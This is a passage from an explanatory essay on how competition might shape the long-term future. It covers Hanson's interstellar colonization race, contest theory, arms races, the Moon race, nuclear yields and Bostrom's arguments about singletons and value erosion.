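The price that colonists would pay for tougher ships shows how harsh the competition is. Suppose that the risk of losing a ship is the same for every light year, and that one ship in a trillion survives the flight. If a better design halves the risk per light year, one in a million survives, and if a further improvement halves it again, one in a thousand does. A colony that could launch a trillion plain ships would do just as well with a million of the first improved design, even if each cost a million times as much.

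### How fast the front moves

Hanson derives a simple equation for the speed of the front. In simplified notation, it is

1/*w* = 1/*v* + *m*/*g*

Here *w* is the speed of the front and *v* is the speed of the ships, both as fractions of the speed of light (*c*). *m* is the share of ships lost per light year, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of a colony when it launches ships.

Take some invented figures. Ships fly at 0.5*c*, 1% of them are lost per light year, and colonies are growing by 5% a year at launch. Flying one more light year takes two years. It also costs the colony another 1% of its ships, which it can make up by growing for an extra fifth of a year before it launches. Each light year therefore costs 2.2 years, and the front moves at 1/2.2, or about 0.455*c*. (At the best flight length, an extra light year costs exactly as much time as the average one. If it cost less, colonists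 would do better to fly farther.)

With these figures, a ship has less than a 1% chance of surviving a flight of 500 light years. A colony sending ships that far would have to launch about 150 for one to arrive.

Suppose another lineage spends half its growth on other things, such as comfort or art, so that its colonies are growing by only 2.5% a year when they launch. They need 0.4 years to make up the same loss, so each light year takes 2.4 years and their front moves at about 0.417*c*. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so in the same time they reach 77% of the volume the first lineage does.

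| Colony growth at launch | Years per light year | Speed of the front | Volume reached, compared with 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.476*c* | 115% |
| 5% | 2.2 | 0.455*c* | 100% |
| 2.5% | 2.4 | 0.417*c* | 77% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 0.333*c* | 39% |
| 0.5% | 4.0 | 0.250*c* | 17% |

The second lineage gets its 77% only if it has a region to itself. If the two set out together in the same direction, the second reaches an oasis 1,000 light years away 200 years after the first and finds it already occupied. Because it is about 8% slower, it could lose nearly every good oasis in that direction.

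Growth matters less once it is fast, because ships spend most of the time in flight. Doubling the growth rate from 5% to 10% speeds up the front by only about 5%. Colonists would gain more from ships that flew at 0.6*c* with the same losses, which would move the front at about 0.536*c*. But faster ships would probably need more resources and fail more often, so colonists would have to balance speed against resources and losses.

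Hanson finds that if the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the front of the expansion don't launch until their colony's growth has started to slow, because before then they gain more by waiting. He suggests that settlers who behaved this way would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed, reversing its long historical acceleration.

### What the fire leaves behind

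Hanson compares colonization of this kind to a wildfire, which burns dry kindling and moves on, leaving most of the thick trunks. Similarly, colonists at the front use whatever they can quickly turn into more ships. They would wait any length of time for an investment whose returns kept up with the front, but they would not pursue one whose returns came after the front had moved on.

Most colonists eventually fall behind through bad luck. They find many oases already occupied, so they stay longer at each one, and their descendants fall further behind with each generation. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they use their resources trying to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Very few of them remain far behind the front.

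A burnt region could look natural, because collecting most of a star's light or mining a cloud of gas might take too long to be worthwhile in a race. Hanson used this to explain why astronomers see so many apparently unused resources. For example, a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that local material blocked less than 1% of each star's light. A wave of colonists might have passed this way long ago and missed our solar system.

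Hanson listed signs that astronomers could look for if this had happened, though he did not claim that it had. They might see a wall of activity at some distance, where the front is now. Nearer to Earth, they might find abandoned mines and launchers, or a strange scarcity of the resources best suited to rapid growth.

He thought that neglecting slower waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. Colonists with different preferences could follow the first wave and use what it left. If they set out from the same place at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, they would cover less than half of its volume. But they could have the trunks within that volume to themselves, and the trunks may contain most of the matter and energy. The most competitive colonists might therefore spread fastest without getting most of the usable resources.

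Hanson also left property rights and other coordination between colonies for later work, along with the possibility that preferences drift among colonists who have fallen far behind. Selection for speed acts mainly at the front, so settlers thousands of light years behind it, with little hope of catching up, might develop other preferences.

In a 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that coordination would have to happen before settlers are out of reach. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped ships after settlers who break the rules. This becomes harder as growth and innovation slow. Once enough settlers with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, threats and rewards from home no longer affect what happens at the front. Hanson thinks a strong, stable government could avoid this outcome if it kept every colonist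 to nearly the same standard personality for a million years.

He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He offers his analysis of the race as a baseline for comparing other possibilities, not as a confident forecast.

### Could a happier civilization keep up?

The slower lineage in the worked example lost ground because it spent resources on other things during the race. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that such a lineage could delay that spending until the race was over. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations, one that wants to fill the universe with rich, happy lives and one that only wants to expand as fast as possible. The first can send out ships like its neighbour's and settle everything within reach before it starts creating those lives.

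The happy civilization's ships would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. But any ship would already need an enormous store of maps, designs and software, as well as fuel and machinery, so a few more instructions would add very little. Shulman guessed that they might slow the ship by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the happy civilization would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the delays both sides could expect from accidents.

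Even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive if there were always more oases ahead. But the expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before the handicap can matter. Shulman also argued that values would drift much less among digital settlers than among living things, because computers can compare copies and correct errors.

Hanson largely agreed. He replied that a patient civilization could do well if it competed as hard as everyone else and used an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis was too far behind the front to matter. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a ship is a different problem from finding a person that patient.

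The figure of one part in a trillion is a guess, but even a handicap a thousand times larger would put the happy civilization only ten light years behind. A mistake about when to stop racing could do much more harm. Colonies lose the places ahead of them if they settle down too early and waste resources if they settle down too late. The instructions also have to be right before the first ship leaves, because correcting them later means catching up with every ship that carries them.

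Shulman's argument is also stronger on who gets the resources than on how much is left. If both civilizations use up most of their resources in the race, the happy one gets a fair share of only the little that remains. He expected this waste to fall as the reachable universe filled up, because there would be fewer places left to win. The happy civilization would then have no reason to use up the resources of the last places it reached on racing further.

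### Long flights and few generations

Selection has more chances to change what colonists value when there are more generations of colonies. The number of generations depends on how far a ship can travel in one flight. Hanson assumes that no ship could reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one flight. If each flight covered 500 light years, settlers would need 200 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. A lineage that became slightly faster with each generation could end up far ahead.

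In 2013 Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued that a civilization could use a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes straight to every galaxy it could reach. Each probe would then build others to settle the stars around it. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that this plan involves few generations of probes, so competition might favour different strategies from the ones in Hanson's model.

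Competition could be strong even over few generations. If ten groups with different values launched probes on the same day, the fastest would reach every galaxy first. But with few generations, small changes would have less time to build up, so the values that spread would more likely be ones that somebody held at the start.

Sandberg also calculates what speed would cost. Suppose that a civilization makes a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and converts the rest, perfectly, into the energy to launch them. The probes then travel at

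*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

Probes fly at 0.8*c* if 60% of the mass goes into them, at about 0.995*c* if 10% does, and at about 0.99995*c* if 1% does. Going from 10% to 1% takes ten times the resources per probe and shortens a trip of a million light years by about 5,000 years, or 0.5%. A civilization in a close race might use the extra resources, but one with no rivals would have little reason to.

Eventually dust and radiation would make it too dangerous to go any faster. Sandberg finds that settlers could gather enough resources to reach even extreme speeds from a region that is tiny compared with the universe they could settle. On his figures, the resources of one solar system would be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy at about 0.87*c*. At a much higher speed, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to create particles as the probe hit it. Reaching that speed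 would require resources from a region about 464 times as wide as one containing a single solar system's worth. If nearby space contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light year, as in one of his examples, the larger region has a radius of less than 2,000 light years. By comparison, the farthest places any ship could reach are about 15 billion light years away.

Gathering resources first can help a group arrive sooner, even over short distances. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe at 0.83*c* to a place 200 light years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A weaker group that can manage only 0.55*c* would take 361 years if it went directly, but it could arrive after 214 years if it first settled nearby space and pooled the resources there for a faster probe. The stronger group could have done the same, and with equal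 information the side with more resources usually wins.

Racing groups may also have a reason to finish their technology before they leave. Over a billion light years, waiting a year to travel about one part in a billion faster is worthwhile, because the later ship will overtake the earlier one. Sandberg suggests that rival groups might hold back until they reach technological maturity. A weaker group would have a reason to leave early and secretly, since it would lose a fair race. His argument adds something that Hanson's model assumes, but it applies only to groups already preparing to settle other galaxies.

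Sandberg concludes that settling space on a large scale would probably not waste much of its resources, except when rivals have all reached the speed limit. They can gain nothing by going faster, but they can still send more probes and hope that the other side's fail. Hoffman's model of a tournament between rulers gives an idea of how much this could waste. Suppose two equal rivals each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of the total effort. Each uses up a quarter of a galaxy, half of everything it has. They then divide the new galaxy equally, which they could have agreed to do at the start.

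Even if the race itself consumes little, using up resources early may be very wasteful. Sandberg cites an estimate that resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times more if their owners saved them for the far future. He warns that enforcement becomes impossible over large distances, so settlers who left without good rules could still cause enormous waste.

### Would aggressive civilizations get that far?

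The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman expected selection to have the opposite effect. In a 1983 paper that Hanson quotes, they argue that violent civilizations do not last long once they have weapons that can destroy them. They argue that the survivors have learned to live with others in mutual respect, so the societies that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to do so aggressively. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis thought the distances between stars would limit growth, and that only civilizations that gave up their drive for material growth would survive.

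Sagan and Newman may be right that war eliminates many civilizations early. But this would remove conquerors, and the settlers at the front of Hanson's wave don't have to conquer anyone because they take places that nobody owns. A society could have given up war thousands of years ago and still contain one group eager to settle empty space before anyone else.

Sagan and Newman partly anticipated this problem, since they said that mutual respect would have to extend, with very high precision, to every state and every individual. A civilization seems unlikely to achieve this just by surviving its wars. It would probably also need some way to restrain the few who disagreed, and then enforcement would account for much of what Sagan and Newman attributed to selection.

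Hanson's later work suggests that a few expanding civilizations would come to control most of the universe, even if almost all others stayed at home. In 2021 he, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published a model of loud, or grabby, aliens, which are civilizations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

The model would explain why humanity seems to have appeared early. Many stars will burn for trillions of years, so most civilizations should arise long after ours. But if expanders will fill the universe fairly soon, a civilization like ours can only appear early. The paper estimates that expanders already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and could meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand so fast that they would arrive soon after their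 light did.

These figures depend on the assumption that humanity arose at a fairly typical time for a civilization that might go on to expand. The model also doesn't test whether competition makes expanders fast, because their speed is inferred from the fact that we see no other civilizations. It treats colonized space quite differently from Hanson's 1998 paper, in which a wave of settlers could pass through a region and leave it looking almost untouched.

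### Can settlers hold what they reach?

The offence-defence balance determines whether the race ends when somebody lands. In 1998 Hanson mostly left out the resources needed to defend an oasis. In his 2008 chapter he assumes that defence is easy, because a colony that has been growing for a while has far more resources than an invader can bring. He allows that long-range weapons that could destroy a colony might still be within an attacker's means. Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a claimed place, partly because a losing defender could use up its resources instead of handing them over, leaving the invader worse off than before.

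In a 2026 talk for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with technology close to the physical limits. An attacker in Andromeda could fire powerful lasers at the Milky Way without warning, but by the time the beams arrived, the attacker's information about the target would be 5 million years old. The attacker could still hit a planet or a star, whose movements are predictable, but not a settlement that kept changing its orbit.

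Missiles flying close to the speed of light could steer towards a moving target, but even at 0.9*c* they could give the defender more than 250,000 years of warning. A small push from a laser would make them miss, so the defender would not have to destroy them. Invasion ships would have to slow down before they arrived, and their exhaust would reveal them. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, and that each galaxy would probably end up belonging to whoever reached it first.

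The advantage of defence alone doesn't support Wiblin's further inference that few of the universe's resources would go to waste. If nobody can take a settled galaxy, fighting over it has little point, but arriving first matters even more. Wiblin himself describes the settlement phase as a "land grab" lasting a few million years. Easy defence could therefore replace a long war with a more intense race, and the waste would depend on how much settlers could gain from speed and extra ships.

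The threat of war would still affect how people lived. To be safe, a civilization would have to avoid gathering around stars and spread over billions of moving settlements. Millidge points out that this sacrifices some efficiency and slows communication, and that the lasers needed for an attack look much like equipment for sending power between stars. In Jervis's terms, defence would have the advantage, but offensive and defensive weapons would be hard to tell apart. Civilizations could often be secure at the same time, but each would have reason to keep preparing for an attack that might never come.

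Millidge thinks the defender's advantage would be much smaller between neighbouring solar systems, because the information used to aim a laser would be only years or centuries out of date. Many colonies in Hanson's model are this close together, so a result about galaxies millions of light years apart gives his assumption only limited support. If attack had the advantage at short range, settlers would have to devote more resources to defence and hiding, and fast lineages might lose their colonies to better-armed ones behind them.

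*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that in conflict between present-day states, space favours the side that seizes the initiative by attacking. Defenders would have to counterattack at once instead of relying on fortifications. Kleitz accepts that this could encourage first strikes, but thinks deterrence and arms control could reduce the danger. This is compatible with Millidge's view, because today's satellites follow predictable orbits close to potential attackers and so have almost none of the advantages that would protect a galaxy.

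These arguments all concern an attacker who wants to take something or weaken a rival. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) considers attackers or careless experimenters who might destroy everything. The most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. No defence would help if somebody could trigger it. Stone puts the chance that it is physically possible at 50%, and argues more generally that weapons at the limits of technology would overwhelm any defence.

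Spreading out normally protects a civilization from disaster, but here it would increase the danger because more people could cause one. Suppose, again with invented figures, there are 100 billion settled systems, and each has one chance in a trillion per century of setting off a disaster that destroys the galaxy. The galaxy then has roughly a 10% chance of destruction every century, and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years. This assumes that the systems' risks are independent. If physics rules out vacuum decay, all 100 billion systems are safe from it, and if they all have the same reliable safeguards, the risk could be far lower.

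Competition for resources would not favour anyone who used such a weapon, because using it would leave nothing to win. Competition might still favour those willing to threaten its use, if more cautious rivals gave way. Stone thinks the most likely user would be someone with no interest in winning, who wanted to end suffering across the galaxy and saw destroying the galaxy as the only way.

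## Would the winners reach the limits of technology or only outpace rivals?

Hanson's colonists start with technology that no longer improves. Whether competition could bring a civilization to that point is a separate question, because selection depends on relative capability, while technological maturity is an absolute standard. Suppose physics allows a maximum technology score of 100, and one state has 12 while its neighbour has 10. The first state conquers the second, or the second copies the first, and the average rises from 11 to 12. With scores of 92 and 90, the average would also rise by one point. In both cases no difference in capability remains, so selection can't raise the average again until somebody invents something better.

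Selection can therefore spread inventions, but a civilization will reach maturity only if someone keeps producing them.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, published in 2009, holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A basic capability is something like being able to reach another star, regardless of the kind of engine used.

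On this view, the direction of research matters only in the short run. People may later reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. For example, the physicists who built the first lasers around 1960 were not trying to repair eyes, but surgeons were soon using lasers to do so.

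Competition matters to the conjecture only because it affects whether people keep doing research and what they work on. Bostrom also gives a milder version, in which people obtain most of the important capabilities as long as development continues "on a broad front". A race could keep research going but limit it to far fewer areas.

This is one way the bold version could fail. Bostrom allows that some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues in other areas. Rival states might spend heavily on research forever without attempting something that needs a large, dedicated effort and gives nobody an advantage. One could also accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before it is complete. And a civilization that obtains a capability need not use it.

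### Running to stay in place

Biologists use the name "Red Queen" for competition in which everyone adapts and nobody gets ahead. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen compared how long different groups of organisms had lasted in the fossil record. Within a group, old lineages were about as likely to die out as young ones, so having adapted for longer did not seem to make a lineage safer. Van Valen's explanation was that whenever one species improves, life gets harder for its competitors, predators or prey, so each has to keep adapting to hold its place. He took the name from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

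The Red Queen idea concerns relative position, so rivals can all improve greatly without any of them gaining an advantage. Cheetahs and gazelles can both get faster while cheetahs catch as many gazelles as before. But the improvement can also stop well short of any physical limit. Some newts in western North America carry a powerful nerve poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. In 2008 Charles Hanifin and two colleagues reported that in up to a third of the places they sampled, the snakes were so resistant that the local newts posed little danger to them. Snakes there would gain almost nothing from more resistance, so competition with the newts no longer favours increasing it.

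### Tullock's contest

Hoffman's tournament is a variant of a more general model of a contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 and which shows how much effort rivals can use up in this way. Suppose that *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of everybody's spending. If a rival spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, its expected gain is

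*V* × *x*/*X* − *x*

Spending one more unit raises its chance of winning by about (*X* − *x*)/*X*². It should keep spending until that extra chance is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. Since the rivals are all alike, *X* = *nx*, and the total comes to

*X* = *V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each gains on average, after costs |
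|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Two equal rivals together spend half the prize's value competing for it, and ten spend 90%. If the ten drew lots instead, each would have the same one-in-ten chance of winning but would keep an average of 10% of the prize's value instead of 1%. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that equal rivals would all be better off without the contest, because each spends only to maintain its chance of winning.

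The effect of this spending on technology depends on what the money buys. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing useful, such as lobbying for a monopoly, from those that produce something of value, such as competition for a research prize. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would stop many contests of the first kind and might subsidize the second. An arms race can be either kind. Rivals who buy more of the same rifle cancel out one another's spending and learn very little, but spending on better metalworking may produce lasting improvements in the technology.

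The number of rivals matters too. Ten rivals spend nearly twice as much in total as two, but each one spends 9 instead of 25. If they can all copy one another's discoveries, as Hoffman's European rulers did, progress depends on the total, so more rivals should speed it up. If they keep their work secret, ten laboratories may repeat much of the same research, and the best may get less far than either of two richer ones would.

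Corchón also describes a version in which an exponent, ε, sets how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. When ε is 1, a rival that spends twice as much as another is twice as likely to win, and when ε is 2, it is four times as likely. As long as ε is no more than 2, two equal rivals together spend ε/2 of the prize, which is a quarter of it when ε is 0.5 and all of it when ε is 2. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that every Tullock contest with an exponent of 2 or more uses up the whole prize.

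Rivals should therefore spend heavily on technology that clearly decides contests and little on technology that has only a weak effect on the outcome. They should invest heavily in better missile guidance, for example, but probably not in a theory of how cells age, even if the theory would eventually do far more for people's lives.

A big lead also reduces effort. Hoffman's unequal rulers, whose effort costs 1 and 3 a unit, would both compete if there were no fixed cost to keep the weaker one out. The stronger ruler would make 18.75 units of effort, instead of the 25 needed against an equal, and still win three times out of four. The weaker one would make 6.25. Their combined effort would be 25, compared with 50 for two equal rulers, although the stronger ruler could easily afford to do more.

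### How people behave in contests

Laboratory experiments support most of these patterns, but people spend more than the model predicts. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reviews studies in which participants compete for money. Across 30 experiments with contests like Tullock's, participants spent on average 72% more than predicted. Two rivals who overspent by that much would together spend 86% of the prize's value, and three would spend more than the prize was worth. In some experiments, participants lost money on average.

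One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta had participants compete for a prize worth nothing, and those who spent money just to win also spent more when there was a real prize. Other explanations include mistakes, impulsiveness and a desire to do better than other people instead of as well as possible. If governments behave like these participants, they may spend more on a race than its prize is worth and still be competing for relative position. The comparison is doubtful, though, because a defence ministry has more time to think and far more to lose than someone playing for small sums in a laboratory.

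The experiments also confirm that total effort rises with the number of rivals, that weaker players cut back against stronger ones, and that effort falls when luck matters more. In races with several rounds, effort falls as one side gets further ahead. Competitors therefore seem to try hardest when a race is close, and a decisive lead can end that effort long before anyone reaches a physical limit.

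### Slow research

Some research takes longer than a threatened state can wait. Suppose a state diverts money from its army to a research programme, which adds three percentage points to its yearly risk of conquest until the programme pays off. The state has a 74% chance of surviving the added risk if the programme takes 10 years, 22% if it takes 50, and about 5% if it takes 100. Around 20 states would have to start a 100-year programme for one, on average, to finish it.

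Even a safe state may see little point in paying for knowledge that its rivals can copy. If a discovery makes every army 10% stronger, the state that paid for it has less money and no relative advantage. States competing only for relative power would prefer inventions they can keep to themselves. Real governments fund open science, but they also want cures and prosperity, so their funding is not good evidence of what competition alone would produce.

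### Strategies that beat one another in a circle

Some contests have no single best strategy for everyone to approach. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types, which Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in 1996. Orange-throated males hold large territories and push out blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and slip into the orange males' territories to mate. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow-throated males away. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common, so the population cycles through the three types about every six years without the lizards getting better overall.

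Armies can face a similar cycle. Pikemen can stop a cavalry charge, archers can shoot down a block of pikemen, and cavalry can ride down archers in the open. A general who always adopts whatever beats the current enemy could change armies three times and end up with the first one again.

But this is a weaker obstacle to maturity than it looks, because a general who returns to cavalry still knows how to train archers. A society that remembers all three methods has gained something with each change, and it can combine them. There may be no single best army, but the circle would hold technology back only if each generation forgot the skills it was not using. Writing and universities make this less likely, though a skill that depends on practice can still disappear with the last people who had it.

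### A race that ends in ruin

Bostrom sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau, and a posthuman condition. Competition could lead to extinction or recurrent collapse if rivals build weapons that destroy them before they reach technological maturity.

Even a small annual risk becomes serious if development takes centuries. If a race carries a 1% chance of ending civilization each year, civilization has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. A race that was twice as fast as peaceful development could still be the worse way to reach technological maturity if it were dangerous enough. For example, if peaceful development took 1,000 years at no risk and a race took 500 years at 1% a year, racing would cut the chance of reaching maturity from certainty to less than 1%.

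After a collapse, unlike an extinction, survivors could start again. But if every recovery leads to the same weapons and rivalry, civilization could repeat the cycle many times without getting past the stage at which it destroys itself.

### After the Moon race

Crewed lunar flight shows what can happen to a technology when a race ends. In November 1962 President Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that the priority was to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, and that he was otherwise "not that interested in space". American astronauts landed in July 1969. Five more crews landed, the last in December 1972, and nobody went back for more than half a century.

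The Moon landings stopped even though engineers had not reached a limit. NASA had already built two more of the Saturn V rockets that carried astronauts to the Moon, and their stages are now in museums. During 1970 it cancelled three planned landings. The United States later started a programme to return to the Moon but dropped it in 2010.

China has since become a rival. *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, is intent on getting Americans back to the lunar surface before Chinese astronauts arrive. In April 2026, the Artemis II mission took four people around the Moon. NASA (2026) plans to send the crew of the next mission, Artemis III, to low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems for later landings. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon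 landing* (2026), the agency will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin only once tests make the choice obvious.

China wants to land two people on the Moon by 2030, after uncrewed tests in 2027, 2028 and 2029. In late November 2026, its space agency said that the new spacecraft and a version of its rocket would soon go through joint exercises at the launch site (People's Daily, *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the United States is the only country to have put people on the Moon, and it can't currently do it again.

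The timing fits the idea that rivalry drives effort only while the result is in doubt, but rivalry isn't the whole explanation. NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, partly because the most expensive development work was already under way or finished. The first Artemis target, a landing in 2024, slipped repeatedly even as China's programme advanced, and Isaacman blames "institutional inertia and misplaced priorities" for holding the American programme back. People also had little to do on the Moon that justified the cost, so a world government might have stopped going too, or never gone.

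Other space technology kept improving after 1972, as governments and companies built much better satellites and robotic probes for military, commercial and scientific uses. A society can therefore lose interest in one capability while still advancing in many others. By Bostrom's reasoning, better rockets and computers should eventually make the Moon easy to reach, even for people who care little about it.

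### Why bombs got smaller

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because the rivalry continued for decades after the first ones appeared. A hydrogen bomb has no known upper limit on its explosive power, since designers can add more stages. In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, equal to ten billion tons of TNT, but nobody built it. The largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons, reduced from the 100 its designers had originally planned.

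After that, yields went down. The most powerful bomb the United States ever deployed, at about 25 megatons, left service in 1976. By the mid-2020s, the largest in its arsenal was about 1.2 megatons, and most American warheads were far smaller.

This is partly because a bomb's energy spreads out in three dimensions, so the area it destroys grows more slowly than its yield. Ten one-megaton bombs destroy about twice the area that one ten-megaton bomb does. Accuracy matters even more against a small, hardened target such as a missile silo, where halving a warhead's miss distance has roughly the same effect as an eightfold increase in yield. As guidance improved, planners could destroy the same target with a smaller warhead and fit several on one missile.

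Military planners cared about destroying particular targets, and competition improved whatever helped them do that, so falling yields don't show that nuclear technology went backwards. A prediction in 1961 that the arms race would push explosive power to its physical limit would have been wrong, even though the race continued. More generally, competitive selection may raise capability a great deal while leaving many of its dimensions far below what physics allows. Hoffman's account of China, whose rulers often had better reasons to buy horses than guns, also supports this conclusion.

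The number of warheads is better evidence that a race can reverse. The cuts that Kemp points to took the world total from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 by the mid-2020s. In Richardson's equations, too, arms can settle at a level that reflects fear and cost instead of rising to whatever is possible. But China has been enlarging its arsenal in recent years, so the decline may not last. The states that made the cuts also still know how to build the weapons, so their capability has fallen far less than their stockpiles.

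### Would a monopoly do better?

Competing societies may stop short of the limits of technology and still get further than a society with no rivals. Tokugawa Japan fell behind in guns after unification ended its wars, and according to Andrade, Chinese weapons fell behind during a long peace.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason why a secure monopolist might neglect inventions. Suppose a monopolist makes 100 a year and could make 120 with a new process. The monopolist would gain only 20 from the process, while a newcomer that used it to take over the market would gain 120. If the research costs the equivalent of 50 a year, the monopolist won't pay for it, but the newcomer will. If the monopolist expects the newcomer to succeed, however, its calculation changes, because it stands to lose the 100 it already makes.

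More competition does not always lead to more innovation, though. In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four colleagues studied British firms' patents and found that innovation was highest in industries with moderate competition. They argued that close rivals innovate to get ahead of each other, but that when competition is very intense, firms that have fallen behind see too little profit in catching up. Sheremeta describes similar discouragement in laboratory contests. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention. Competition in industry is also milder than in the selection argument, because a bankrupt firm's employees can find other jobs.

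Intense competition could also make people extremely patient, like the settlers in Hanson's model, who have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the front. Far from where the expansion began, the front moves outward at a steady speed and keeps the same shape, so a colony's value to its founders depends only on how close to the front it starts, whatever the date. The settlers would trade a ship today for slightly more than one ship at the front in a million years.

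Research could meet this condition more easily than most investments. Suppose that a colony at the front starts a 1,000-year project, and that the front moves at 0.455*c*, as in the earlier example. When the project ends, the front is 455 light years away. A radio message would catch up with it about 835 years later, but a ship flying at 0.5*c* would take around 10,000 years, and at the losses assumed in that example, practically no ship would survive the trip. So settlers who had fallen behind could still send useful discoveries by radio to relatives at the front, encrypted if they wanted to keep them from rivals.

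The colonists can be this patient because nobody in the model attacks them while they wait. A state that expects an invasion next year can't. Hanson says only that the result may be relevant to later models of investment in research. The result shows that competition doesn't have to produce short planning horizons, but not that competitors would reach the limits of technology. Sandberg suggests that rival groups might wait until their technology is mature before launching probes to other galaxies, which would give them a more direct reason to reach those limits.

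### What a singleton might leave undone

A singleton has no rivals, but it may still have many reasons to develop technology. Bostrom argues that even an agent with very modest goals could use almost unlimited resources. One that cared only about a small region around its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build defences for that region and computers to plan how best to use it. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made them properly. Once an agent can build probes that copy themselves, collecting more resources takes very little effort, so even a tiny benefit is enough to justify it.

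This argument applies best to a superintelligent agent that pursues a fixed goal without ever being satisfied. A world government of ordinary people might decide that it had enough. Bostrom also lists five reasons why even a superintelligent singleton might forgo a technology:

1. It foresees that it will have no use for the technology.
2. Development would cost too much for what the technology offers, perhaps because the singleton cares little about benefits in the distant future.
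3. One of its final values rules out that line of development.
4. It is not sure that it will remain stable, so it avoids technology that could help rebels or make its own break-up more dangerous. A world government might avoid easy ways of making weapons of mass destruction for this reason.
5. It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds even if breaking it would now be convenient.

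The first two reasons would mostly rule out technologies that the singleton would hardly miss. The other three could permanently rule out something important, and the completion conjecture would then be false even though research continued. Rivals would find it much harder to hold back for any of those three reasons, since each would have to worry that another was developing the technology in secret.

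The fourth reason also brings back some competition, because a singleton would be free of arms races only as long as it felt secure. If it feared a rebellion, it might hold back technology that would be useful to everyone, or spend heavily on surveillance and weapons.

As Bostrom's remark about arms races implies, a secure singleton would not need a better missile just because somebody else had one. But if it dismissed a useful technology, no competitor would be there to prove it wrong. The table shows how a singleton and competing powers would probably differ.

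| | Rivals in a race | A secure singleton |
|---|---|---|
| **Develop** | Whatever helps against current rivals | Whatever serves the singleton's own goals, possibly up to the physical limits |
| **Neglect** | Slow research, discoveries that others can copy, and anything that gives no advantage | Technology that it has no use for, finds too costly or has ruled out |
| **Waste** | Effort that cancels out, and possibly everything if the race ends in ruin | Opportunities that it wrongly rejects, with no rival to expose the mistake |

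## Would a world shaped by competition keep what people value?

If rivals neglect any technology that gives them no advantage, they may also neglect other things people value, such as art, leisure and care for the weak, which take time and resources they could spend on growing or fighting. Value erosion is the permanent loss of much of the future's worth because competition removes what does not help in competing. It could happen without a war or disaster, even if a civilization kept getting richer and more capable.

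### Bostrom's two bleak futures

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues against trusting evolution to keep producing good things just because it has already produced minds, language and reason. That record may owe a lot to luck. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on unbroken progress. The trend could also end even if it was not due to luck.

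Bostrom describes two ways that what people value could be lost without a catastrophe. Both involve uploads, which are working copies of human minds on computers. In the first, engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and connect them with modules from other minds. Modules that fit a common standard earn more, so they spread. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module. Later it might rent a language module, and eventually an executive module to make its personal decisions. Some uploads would prefer to do these things themselves, as some people like to knit their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient and would lose out over time.

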